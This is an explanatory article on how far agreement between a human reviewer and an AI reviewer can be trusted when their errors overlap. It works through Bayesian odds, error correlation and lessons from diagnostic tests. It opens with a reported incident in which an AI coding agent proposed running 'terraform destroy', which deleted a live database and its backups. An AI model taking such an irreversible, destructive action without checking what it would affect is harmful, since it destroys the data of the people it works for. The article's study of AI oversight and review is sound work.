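# How much to trust an AI that agrees with its human reviewer when both can make the same mistake

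## What it means for a human reviewer and an AI to agree

In human–AI review, a person and an AI system judge the same piece of work, such as a chatbot's answer, a code change or a medical scan, before anyone acts on it. Many organisations treat the work as settled once the two agree. How far their agreement can be trusted depends largely on whether they make mistakes on the same pieces of work or on different ones, which cannot be known from their agreement alone.

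Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, lost its live database when an AI agent ran a command that both of them had thought sensible. He describes the incident in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second project with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it controls in a "state file". That file was still on his old laptop. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create about a hundred resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. He stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the new resources and leave the live system alone. Meanwhile, he copied over a zip archive containing the real state file. The agent unpacked it into its working folder, so the state file there now listed the live system.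 The agent then said that deleting resources one by one was boring and offered to run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought that made sense. The website went down, and the database and its nightly backups disappeared, though Amazon's cloud service later recovered a copy.

Grigorev and the agent both approved the plan, and both were wrong about what the state file now contained. The agent had proposed the plan itself, so its approval was a weaker check than a separate AI reviewer's would have been. Earlier in the session, the agent had advised a separate Terraform project for the new work, and Grigorev at least had to consider that advice before he overruled it. But nobody rechecked the command they agreed on. Grigorev does not blame the agent. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*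 quotes his admission that he "over-relied on the AI agent to run Terraform commands".

### Where a second opinion from AI comes in

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, and can correct or stop it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out that oversight today ultimately depends on human judgement, which also shapes how developers train the systems. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the European Commission's *Article 14* text adds that, with some exceptions, nobody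 may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An AI could not replace either person, and two people who conferred first might not count as having verified the match separately.

Most oversight has no such rule. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and the outputs they must check keep getting longer, so organisations add an AI. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists the jobs language models now do as judges: they grade benchmark answers, filter training text, supply reward signals for training and monitor systems in use. In other settings, the AI works alongside a person. A fact-checker compares findings with a model's, a programmer and an AI reviewer read the same code change, or a radiologist and an image-reading program examine the same mammogram.

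AI agents act as well as answer, so the review has to come before the action. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that lets a developer review a coding agent's plan and authorise the work before it starts. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a model as the supervisor of an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor receives the task, the steps so far and the pending action, and either lets the agent proceed or substitutes a different action. It can intervene only once in a run. Under its instructions, breaking a run that was going to succeed and letting a mistake through both count against it. A company that used both kinds of check would have a human approval and an AI approval for the same plan, and would have to decide how much confidence the two together justify.

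When a human reviewer and an AI disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the reviewer looks again or a third person does. Agreement prompts no further review, and saving work was usually the reason for adding the AI. Gorbett and colleagues observe that when two judges agree, nothing signals whether they are both right or both mistaken. The organisation therefore learns much more about the cases its reviewers disagree on than about the rest. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) analyse a similar problem, in which AI agents screen a large collection and an expensive human assessor sees only what they pass on. However much data the system gathers, the assessor's decisions cannot show how many worthwhile items the agents left out, unless someone makes assumptions about the agents or judges a sample of what they did not pass on. With two reviewers, the items that go unexamined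 are those they both approved.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, used a second model to re-judge a set of earlier decisions. It declined to call the result verification because a second model's agreement does not rule out errors common to both.

### The terms, with one running example

An item is the thing under review, and it is either good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it. For example, one task in *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a collection of tasks for household robots, is to heat water with a kettle in the microwave, then put a potato on the countertop and slice it. A planning model writes a plan that completes the task but leaves the boiling water unattended for too long, so the plan is a bad item even though it follows the instruction.

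A verdict is a reviewer's decision to approve or reject an item. Shi and colleagues, for example, asked people and models whether a household robot should carry out a given task or refuse it. A reviewer who approves a dangerous task has made a false approval, and if the person and the AI both approve it, that is a false agreement. They also agree falsely if they both reject a good task, but that only causes a delay, while approving a dangerous one could damage the home. Unless stated otherwise, the false-agreement rate is the share of bad items that both reviewers approve, which is also Gorbett and colleagues' definition.

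Suppose an agent produces 1,000 plans and 100 of them are bad. The base rate, meaning the share of bad items before anyone reviews them, is 10%. A human reviewer approves 20 of the bad plans and 810 of the 900 good ones. An AI reviewer makes the same number of mistakes of each kind. Both reviewers approve 729 of the good plans and 4 of the bad ones. The false-agreement rate is 4 of the 100 bad plans, or 4%. The residual risk, which is the share of jointly approved items that are bad, is 4 out of 733, or about 0.5%.

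These two percentages are easy to confuse, but only the residual risk depends on the base rate of bad plans. If half of the 1,000 plans were bad and the reviewers behaved as before, they would jointly approve 20 bad plans and 405 good ones. The false-agreement rate would still be 4%, but the residual risk would be 4.7%.

The figure of 4 jointly approved bad plans assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a plan is good or bad, knowing one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Of the 100 bad plans, the AI approves 4 of the 20 that the human approved and 16 of the 80 that the human rejected. The rate is 20% in both cases, so knowing the human's verdict on a bad plan doesn't help predict the AI's. The condition matters because the verdicts are correlated across all 1,000 plans. That correlation is harmless, since it arises from both reviewers approving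 most good plans and rejecting most bad ones.

Suppose instead that the AI approves 14 of the 20 bad plans that the human approved and 6 of the 80 that the human rejected. It still approves 20 bad plans in total, but it now approves 70% of those the human missed and only 7.5% of those the human caught, so it is least reliable on the plans where the human needed help.

Error correlation measures this overlap: how much more often two reviewers err on the same items than their error rates alone imply. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on how well people and models spot synthetic legal evidence, gives a plain recipe. Record for each image whether each rater got it right, then correlate the two records. For right/wrong records the result is the coefficient phi. If h is the human's error rate, a the AI's, and b the share of items that both get wrong, then

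phi = (b − h × a) / √( h(1 − h) × a(1 − a) )

For the 100 bad plans in the overlapping case, h and a are both 0.20 and b is 0.14, so phi is (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.63. In the independent case, b is 0.04 and phi is 0. Shi and colleagues also use the numerator alone, which they call "excess joint error". Here it is 0.10, or ten extra shared mistakes per hundred bad plans.

A phi value is hard to interpret without knowing which items it was computed on. Gorbett and colleagues use only false claims, while Shi and colleagues use all items. The choice can change the result substantially. In the overlapping case, the two reviewers' phi is only about 0.11 over all 1,000 plans, much lower than on the bad plans alone, because each reviewer also wrongly rejects 90 good plans, and those rejections overlap no more than they would by chance.

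### Agreeing often and being wrong together

The agreement rate is the share of all items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It includes items that both got right and items that both got wrong, but people often read it as if it counted only those that both got right. Here are the two versions of the running example side by side.

| 1,000 plans, 100 of them bad | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
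|---|---|---|
| Bad plans the human approves | 20 | 20 |
| Bad plans the AI approves | 20 | 20 |
| Bad plans both approve | 4 | 14 |
| Good plans both approve | 729 | 729 |
| Agreement rate | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Residual risk after both approve | 0.5% | 1.9% |

With overlapping errors, the agreement rate rises by two points, which might look like good news to anyone watching only that rate, but the residual risk more than triples. The human working alone would have approved 830 plans, 20 of them bad, for a residual risk of 2.4%. The AI's approval looks like a full second opinion from the outside, but it lowers that risk by only about half a percentage point.

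Two accurate reviewers will usually agree even if their errors are independent. If each is right on 95% of items, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05) and both be wrong on only 0.25%. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that two reviewers share their errors. It doesn't prove that they are accurate either, because two reviewers who approve everything always agree, and their joint approval leaves the risk of a bad item at the base rate.

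How much we can learn from two reviewers' agreement depends on whether they make the same errors, as well as on how accurate each one is. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two judges who wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. If the first judge also makes every error the second makes, both accept 5%, ten times as many, though each judge is as accurate as before. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) makes the same point about systems that look for errors in scientific papers, where two systems with the same detection rate may catch the same errors or entirely different ones. Chang and Zhang prove that, without assumptions about how the agents err, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, so someone has to find out the truth about at least some of the items.

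### Why two reviewers might fail on the same items

Reviewers who never communicate can still share errors. Four sources of dependence matter most for a person paired with an AI:

- Some items are hard for everyone. If 25 of the 100 bad plans are subtle, and each reviewer approves 80% of the subtle ones and none of the others, each approves 20 bad plans as before, but on average they jointly approve 16 instead of 4, even if they judge each subtle plan quite independently.
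- Both reviewers see the same evidence. If a person and an AI both read an agent's summary of its plan, and the summary omits the dangerous step, neither has much chance of catching it.
- The AI learned from human text and human judgements. A misconception that is common in the text, or a weakness among human raters for confident and fluent answers, can end up in the model as well as in the person beside it.
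- One reviewer has seen the other's answer. A person who reads the AI's verdict first may adopt it, mistake included, and the second verdict is then little more than a copy.

Grigorev's case plausibly involved at least two of these. He heard the agent's proposal before forming a view, and neither he nor the agent went back to check what the state file listed. Some of the sources are also easier to address than others. An organisation can stop copying through blind review, in which each reviewer records a verdict before seeing the other's, and it can give the two reviewers different evidence. Blind review doesn't help when a plan's flaw is hard for anyone to see.

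Three questions remain. According to probability theory, how much should an AI's agreement raise our confidence, given the two reviewers' error rates and how much their errors overlap? How large is that overlap when researchers measure it, and how does it change once people have seen the AI's answer? And when both reviewers approve an item, should a review pipeline accept it, give the agreement less weight, or send a share of such items to someone else?

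## How much an AI's agreement should change the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which an AI's approval should change the odds that a plan is good when a human has already approved it. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. If 900 of 1,000 plans are good and 100 are bad, the odds that a plan is good are 9 to 1. A reviewer's approval multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of good plans the reviewer approves divided by the share of bad plans the reviewer approves.

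Suppose both reviewers approve 20% of the bad plans, as in the earlier example, and 95% of the good ones, slightly more than before. The human's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, and raises the odds that a plan is good from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1. Out of 1,000 plans, the human approves 855 good ones and 20 bad ones, so 2.3% of the approved plans are bad.

The AI's approval needs a slightly different ratio, because the only plans still in question are those the human has approved:

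likelihood ratio of agreement = P(AI approves | good, human approved) / P(AI approves | bad, human approved)

The vertical bar means "given that". The bottom line equals the AI's error rate over all bad plans only if the AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the same caution for pairs of medical tests.

If the errors are independent, the ratio is again 4.75, so the odds rise to about 203 to 1 and 0.5% of the plans both approve are bad. If the AI instead approves exactly what the human approves, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1 and the risk stays at 2.3%.

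### The joint error rate and its limits

For the cases in between, we need the share of bad plans that both reviewers approve. Rearranging the definition of phi gives it. If p1 and p2 are the two false approval rates and ρ is the phi between the reviewers' errors on bad plans, then

P(both approve | bad) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Shi and colleagues call the second term the excess joint error. With ρ at 0.4, both reviewers approve 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 of the bad plans, or 10.4 in 100 instead of 4. For good plans, p1 and p2 are the rates at which the reviewers approve good plans, and the same formula gives 0.9025 + 0.4 × 0.0475, or about 92%.

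When the human and the AI have the same approval rate p, the AI approves a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the items the human approved. That share is 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 52%, for bad plans and 97% for good plans. Dividing 97% by 52% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

| 1,000 plans, 100 of them bad | Bad plans approved | Good plans approved | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
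| Human alone | 20 | 855 | – | 2.3% |
| Both, correlation 0 | 4 | 812 | 4.75 | 0.5% |
| Both, correlation 0.4 | 10.4 | 829 | 1.9 | 1.2% |
| Both, correlation 1 | 20 | 855 | 1 | 2.3% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the AI's approval still reduces risk nearly three-fifths as much as an independent reviewer's would. That correlation is a little above the 0.26 to 0.34 that *Can You Trust What You See?* measured between people and single models, and well below the 0.66 to 0.84 it measured between models.

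The false approval rates also put hard limits on the overlap, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both approve | bad) ≤ min(p1, p2)

Two reviewers cannot both approve more bad plans than the stricter one approves. If the percentages of bad plans they each approve add up to more than 100%, they must both approve some of the same ones. When each approves 20 out of 100 bad plans, the number they both approve can be anything from 0 to 20. If it were 0, the AI's approval of a plan the human had approved would prove the plan good.

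The upper bound also limits phi, which can reach 1 only when the two error rates are equal. Suppose that out of 100 bad plans, the human approves 20 and the AI only 5. Phi is then at most about 0.46, which it reaches when the human has also approved all 5 of the AI's. Even in that worst case, the AI rejects 15 of the human's 20 mistakes, and its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 (taking its verdicts on good plans as independent of the human's). Now suppose the AI approves 40 bad plans, including all 20 that the human approved. Phi is 0.61, again the maximum for those rates, but this AI catches none of the human's mistakes, so its agreement provides no evidence that a plan is good. Because the maximum depends on the error rates, Gorbett and colleagues also report phi as a fraction of it.

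### Errors on bad items and errors on good ones

The table used the same correlation for good and bad plans, but the two correlations may differ. Medical statisticians have long modeled them separately. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) uses one covariance between two tests for people who have the disease and another for people who don't, and credits the formulas to a 1985 paper by Vacek.

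An organisation that picks the AI reviewer with the lower overall error correlation can pick the riskier one, because that figure combines errors on bad plans with errors on good ones. Suppose two AIs each approve 20% of bad plans and 95% of good ones, as before. The first AI's errors correlate with the human's at 0.4 on bad plans and not at all on good ones, and 1.3% of the plans that it and the human both approve are bad. The second AI's errors correlate at 0.4 on good plans and not at all on bad ones, and the figure is 0.5%. But phi computed over all 1,000 plans is 0.14 for the first AI and 0.31 for the second, which is the safer one.

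This is because a joint approval is wrong only when the plan is bad. If the reviewers tend to wrongly reject the same good plans, they both approve slightly more good plans, which if anything makes their joint approval more reliable. But their joint rejections become less reliable. With independent errors, about 3% of the plans that both reject are good. If the errors correlate at 0.4 on good plans alone, that rises to 23%. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) reports the equivalent result for veterinary tests: dependence between false positives undermines a rule that requires two positive results, and dependence between missed cases undermines a rule that treats one positive result as enough.

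The two correlations also have different causes. UCSF's *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a chapter from a medical textbook by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, explains that several tests tend to miss the same mild cases of a disease, and tend to give false positives for the same people with some other illness. In an agent's plans, the equivalents would be a subtly dangerous step that both reviewers miss and a harmless deletion that both flag.

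Measurements on AI models suggest that the two correlations can be similar on average and still differ for a given pair. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items with known answers in fact-checking, mathematics, code review and truthfulness. Between openly downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These figures describe the continuous scores that the statistical model assumes behind each yes or no, and they are higher than phi. A value of 0.6 on that scale corresponds to a phi of about 0.41 if each reviewer errs half the time, and to a lower phi when errors are rarer.

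### Why rare alarms are more fragile

Agreement can also mean that both reviewers raise an alarm. If real cases are rare, a modest correlation between the reviewers can remove nearly all the value of the second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two independent flags raise it to 83%, which might well justify starting treatment when a single flag did not.

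Amin and colleagues use the example to show how much an AI can add to what a human already knows, and it does show that, for independent errors. Putting a correlation of 0.4 in both classes into the same figures brings the probability after two flags down to about 12%. Per million patients, the counts are:

| 1,000,000 patients, 1,000 of them ill | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
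|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| Both, correlation 0 | 490 | 100 | 83% |
| Both, correlation 0.4 | 574 | 4,056 | 12% |

Nearly all the change is in the healthy column. Independent reviewers who each raise false alarms 1% of the time raise them together only 0.01% of the time, so even a small amount of extra overlap is large compared with the overlap expected by chance. A correlation of 0.4 makes joint false alarms 41 times as common, compared with 2.6 times for joint false approvals in the plan-approval example. It also cuts the likelihood ratio of the second flag from 70 to about 2. Much smaller correlations matter too. At 0.01, a value that few studies could distinguish from zero, joint false alarms double and the 83% falls to 71%. At 0.05, it falls to 46%.

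Lydia McGrew's *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* makes a related argument about witnesses. A witness can lose credibility by reporting something very improbable, and a second, independent witness can "give back" what the first one lost. In the disease example, the chance that the first reviewer has made a mistake is over 93% after one flag. Whether a second flag restores that reviewer's credibility depends almost entirely on whether the two flags are independent.

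Real test results follow the same pattern. The UCSF chapter uses data on 5,556 fetuses, about 6% of whom had Down syndrome, and two ultrasound signs, extra fluid at the back of the neck and a missing nasal bone. The neck sign has a likelihood ratio of 7.0 and the nasal sign 27.8. If the signs were independent, finding both would have a likelihood ratio of about 194 and would raise the probability of Down syndrome to 92.5%. The actual ratio was 68.8 and the actual probability 81%. Of the 5,223 fetuses without Down syndrome, 36 had both signs, compared with about 12 expected if the signs were independent. Those counts correspond to a phi of only about 0.10. A plausible cause, according to the textbook, is that some healthy fetuses develop slowly or are younger than their doctors think, which produces both false signs together.

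A bowel cancer test is even closer to the disease example. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a stool test for hidden blood twice. Ten of them had cancer. Of the patients who tested positive the first time, 6.5% had cancer. Of those who tested positive both times, 11% did. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the results were independent would have predicted about 40%. That figure is too high because, if the results were independent, only 11 patients without cancer would have tested positive twice, and 63 did. The correlation between the two results was 0.479 among patients without cancer and 0.667 among patients with cancer, though the second figure rests on only ten cases. But repeating one test is more like asking the same AI twice than pairing an AI with a person.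 When Li and Hai reran the same model on the same items, the median correlation on their scale was 1.00.

### Independence at the price of accuracy

An organisation choosing an AI reviewer should consider how accurate the AI is, as well as how little its errors correlate with the human reviewers' errors, because a bad reviewer can easily have a low correlation. If an AI decided by tossing a coin, we would learn nothing from its approval, even though its errors would be independent of anyone else's.

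In the plan-approval example, the AI whose errors have a 0.4 correlation with the human's approves 52% of the bad plans the human approved. An independent AI that approved 52% of all bad plans would catch as many of the human's mistakes, even though its false approval rate is more than two and a half times the first AI's. An AI that approves 45% of bad plans, with a correlation of only 0.1, does slightly worse than the first, because 11 in 100 bad plans are approved by both it and the human, compared with 10.4. Gorbett and colleagues warn about choosing a more "diverse" overseer whose errors are less correlated but more frequent.

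Philosophers of science have found a more general version of the problem. Many held that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier show that this is at best a rule of thumb and that it fails in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested, including when variety means that the sources' reliability is independent. Candidate AIs for a pair of reviewers are best compared by the share of the human's false approvals that each would also approve, together with how many good items each would reject.

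### When agreement adds nothing, or counts against a verdict

An AI's agreement should not change the odds when the AI is as likely to agree with the human's mistaken approvals as with the correct ones. Something close to this happened in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), where AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users two versions of something. Judges that differed in model or in prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real outcomes. The paper attributes this to assumptions the judges share from training, and concludes that on this task consensus was "reproducible, persuasive" and not evidence. This slightly overstates the results, because requiring both panels of judges to be unanimous did improve accuracy a little, though it left 79% of the tests without a prediction.

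Matching mistakes are a particular risk with yes/no verdicts. When people answer an open question, their mistakes usually differ, so two matching answers are some reassurance. A reviewer who must approve or reject a bad item can only be wrong by approving it, so two reviewers who are both wrong will agree. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) analyzes a model that answers reworded versions of one question. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over two possibilities, any answer it gives more than half the time must be right. With three possible wrong answers, more than a third is enough. With only one, no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

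The AI's agreement should lower confidence only if the AI is more likely to approve a plan the human wrongly approved than one the human rightly approved. This will rarely happen when the two reviewers are equally accurate. Suppose each approves 20% of bad plans and 95% of good ones, and their errors on good plans are independent. The correlation between their errors on bad plans would then have to exceed about 0.94. Even with a correlation of 1, the AI's agreement would raise the risk that an approved plan is bad only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

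If the AI rejects many good plans, its agreement can stop being reassuring with much less overlap between its mistakes and the human's. Suppose it approves 60% of good plans, whether or not the human approved them. It approves only 20% of bad plans overall, but 70% of the bad plans that the human approved, perhaps because polished write-ups make both more likely to approve. This AI is useful as the only reviewer, because it approves good plans three times as often as bad ones. But among plans the human has already approved, it approves bad ones more often than good ones. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is 0.86, so agreement raises the risk that a plan is bad from 2.3% to 2.7%. Plans that the human approved and the AI rejected would be slightly safer than plans that both approved.

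That is lower than the odds after the human's approval alone. For the odds to fall below the starting 9 to 1, bad plans would have to be more likely than good ones to win both approvals. The Fréchet bounds rule this out for reasonably accurate reviewers. In the original example, at most 20% of bad plans and at least 90% of good ones win both approvals. It can happen with weak reviewers. If each approves 60% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, and their errors are independent on good plans but identical on bad ones, then 36% of good plans and 40% of bad ones win both approvals.

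Unanimous agreement can become weaker evidence as more people agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines cases where there is a small chance that something has corrupted all the evidence at once, and its main example is a police line-up. In the experiments the paper draws on, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, on the paper's assumptions, an innocent one about 13% of the time. The paper then adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and then falls, without ever reaching 95%. It falls because a fair line-up would probably have produced some dissent among that many witnesses, so a long run of identical answers suggests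 bias. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The researchers' model offers a statistical reason for the rule, though they note that judges who talk to one another are not independent.

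The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose 2 of the 100 bad plans have a flaw that no reviewer can detect from the evidence supplied. Errors are otherwise independent, and each reviewer still approves 20% of bad plans and 95% of good ones. Requiring more reviewers to agree lowers the risk that an approved plan is bad to about 0.29% with four or five reviewers. Beyond that, extra reviewers mostly reject good plans, while the two plans with undetectable flaws are always approved. With ten reviewers, the risk rises to 0.37%. Li and Hai reach a similar result in a different way: when errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign that the item is a bad one that every reviewer misjudges.

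*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 language models label three sets of language-reasoning questions. All 32 disagreed with the human answer key on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, there would have been far fewer than one such question per set. The paper notes that questions that are harder than the rest would also produce clusters like these.

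Finally, all these figures assume that bad items arrive much as they did when someone measured the error rates. Someone trying to get a bad item approved can choose one that the reviewers are poor at catching. Gunn and colleagues discuss this for a computer test of whether a number is prime, which security software repeats until the chance of accepting a non-prime is negligible. An attacker can supply a non-prime that the test is unusually bad at rejecting, so the defender can't rely on the share of non-primes among random numbers and has to assume the number is bad and work out how likely it is to pass. Repeating the test doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion after a month of running, which is more than 2^80 times the risk the mathematics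 of the test predicts, and further repetitions on the same faulty machine would not reduce it.

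## Models for combining experts whose errors are dependent

Statisticians have long studied how to combine experts who tend to be wrong together. The experts in these studies usually gave numbers instead of verdicts, such as a sales forecast or, for an agent's plan, the minutes of downtime it will cause. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, allowed the experts' errors to correlate and merged their forecasts into a single consensus distribution. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the consensus is fairly simple to calculate and quite sensitive to how strongly the errors correlate.

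Suppose the errors in a human's downtime estimates have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the errors in an AI's have a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent, the best combination gives the human's estimate a weight of 80% and the AI's 20%, which reduces the standard deviation to 8.9 minutes. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the AI's best weight is zero, and above 0.5 it is negative. At 0.8, the best estimate is four-thirds of the human's figure minus one-third of the AI's, so if the human estimates 50 minutes and the AI 80, the best estimate is 40.

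This makes sense because, at a correlation of 0.8, the AI's error is an exaggerated version of the human's. It grows by an average of 1.6 minutes for every minute of human error, so when the AI's figure is higher than the human's, both are probably too high. Someone who knew this and corrected for it would again miss by 8.9 minutes. Assuming independence and using the 80/20 weights would increase the miss to 11.5 minutes, which is worse than relying on the human alone.

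### The effective number of reviewers

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) uses the same model to calculate how many independent sources would give as much information as a given set of dependent ones. This smaller number is the effective number of reviewers.

Suppose n reviewers make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair correlate at ρ. No reviewer is better than another, so the best combination is the plain average. Its variance comes from n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

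variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent reviewers would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For two reviewers this is 2/(1 + ρ). As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation ρ | Two reviewers are worth | Ten reviewers are worth | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.0 | none |
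| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |

When the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.4, a second reviewer adds less than half as much information as an independent one would, and no number of reviewers can provide more than the equivalent of two and a half independent ones. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". Researchers now apply the same calculation to panels of AI judges.

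### Why verdicts fit the formula only roughly

The formula assumes that reviewers give numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, that they are unbiased and equally accurate, and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation. A yes/no verdict breaks the first assumption, and a human and an AI will usually break the second.

The likelihood ratios from the earlier examples show how much this matters. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and we can measure evidence in units of one independent approval. In the plan-approval example, the human's approval had a likelihood ratio of 4.75. At a correlation of 0.4, the AI's approval added a ratio of about 1.9, which is 0.40 of a full approval on the logarithmic scale. The pair is therefore worth 1.40 independent reviewers, very close to the formula's 1.43. In the rare-disease example, the same correlation cut the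 second flag's likelihood ratio from 70 to about 2, which is 0.17 of a full flag. That pair is worth only 1.17 reviewers, but the formula still gives 1.43.

Unequal reviewers can produce a worse mismatch. The AI that approved 40 bad plans, including all 20 the human had approved, had a phi of 0.61 with the human. The formula would count the pair as 1.24 reviewers, although the AI's agreement added nothing. The result also depends on which correlation is used. A correlation of 0.6 between the continuous scores behind two verdicts can correspond to a phi of 0.41 or less, and the formula gives 1.25 reviewers at 0.6 but 1.42 at 0.41. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that an exact effective number exists in some cases, while others allow only lower and upper bounds.

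Verdicts are easier to combine when they come with probabilities. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes a common shortcut, the "independent opinion pool", which adds the logarithms of the experts' odds at full weight, as if their errors were independent. The paper builds on earlier models by French and Lindley, in which those logarithms follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, Clemen and Winkler's number applies to yes/no questions too. Suppose a human and an AI are both well calibrated and equally informative, and each moves from even odds to odds of 9 to 1 that a plan is good. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 81 to 1. If their errors correlate at 0.4, each reviewer's log odds get a weight of 1/1.4, and the combined odds are about 23 to 1.

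Even at 23 to 1, the two reviewers together justify 96% confidence, though neither alone was more than 90% sure. Averaging their probabilities would leave the answer at 90%. Forecasting researchers correct for this by "extremizing" the average, or moving it closer to 0 or 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* works out how far to move it when forecasters have partly overlapping information. The average should stay where it is if they all know the same things, and move further the more their information differs.

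### Shared evidence and shared cues

When experts' errors are correlated, it is often because the experts have seen some of the same data. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied someone who receives only summaries of several sets of observations and isn't told which observations appear in more than one set. Clemen (1987), in a later paper with the same title, studied experts whose judgments are dependent because they share information, for both normally distributed measurements and yes/no data.

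Suppose a human and an AI each base a downtime estimate on 10 past incidents, and 4 of the incidents are the same. Together they have seen 16 incidents. A manager who treats the two estimates as independent will believe that 20 incidents support the average. The true figure is 14.3, because averaging the estimates counts each shared incident twice. This matches the effective number of reviewers for a correlation of 0.4, which is 1.43, multiplied by 10 incidents each. To get the full value of 16, the manager would need the data from the incidents themselves, not just the two estimates and the number of shared incidents.

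The summaries can also be ambiguous when the data are yes/no. If each reviewer reports one failure in 10 incidents, the 16 incidents may include two failures, or only one that both reviewers saw.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, asked which features of experts and their evidence make opinions similar. They model an opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as medical test results, plus some random error. Five things then determine how strongly two experts' opinions correlate:

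- how many cues there are
- how strongly the cues correlate with each other
- how unequally each expert weights them
- how similar the two experts' weights are
- how much random error each expert adds

The correlation between the cues has the most influence across most of the model. If the cues all point the same way, experts who weight them quite differently still reach similar answers.

Broomell and Budescu's own data fit their model well. They asked 16 fantasy baseball players to value real players from a few statistics, without seeing the players' names. When the statistics correlated with each other at 0.74, different participants' valuations correlated at 0.88, against a predicted 0.92. In a group whose statistics correlated at 0.27, the valuations correlated at 0.61, against a predicted 0.60. With only 16 participants in four groups, the experiment tests the model more than it measures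 how similar experts are. Broomell and Budescu also cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

Judging from the model, replacing the AI in a review pipeline with one that weighs the evidence differently may change little if the AI and the human reviewer still read the same file. The researchers also found that adding another judge usually helped more than giving every judge another cue. When the cues were already highly correlated, another cue could slightly reduce the group's value.

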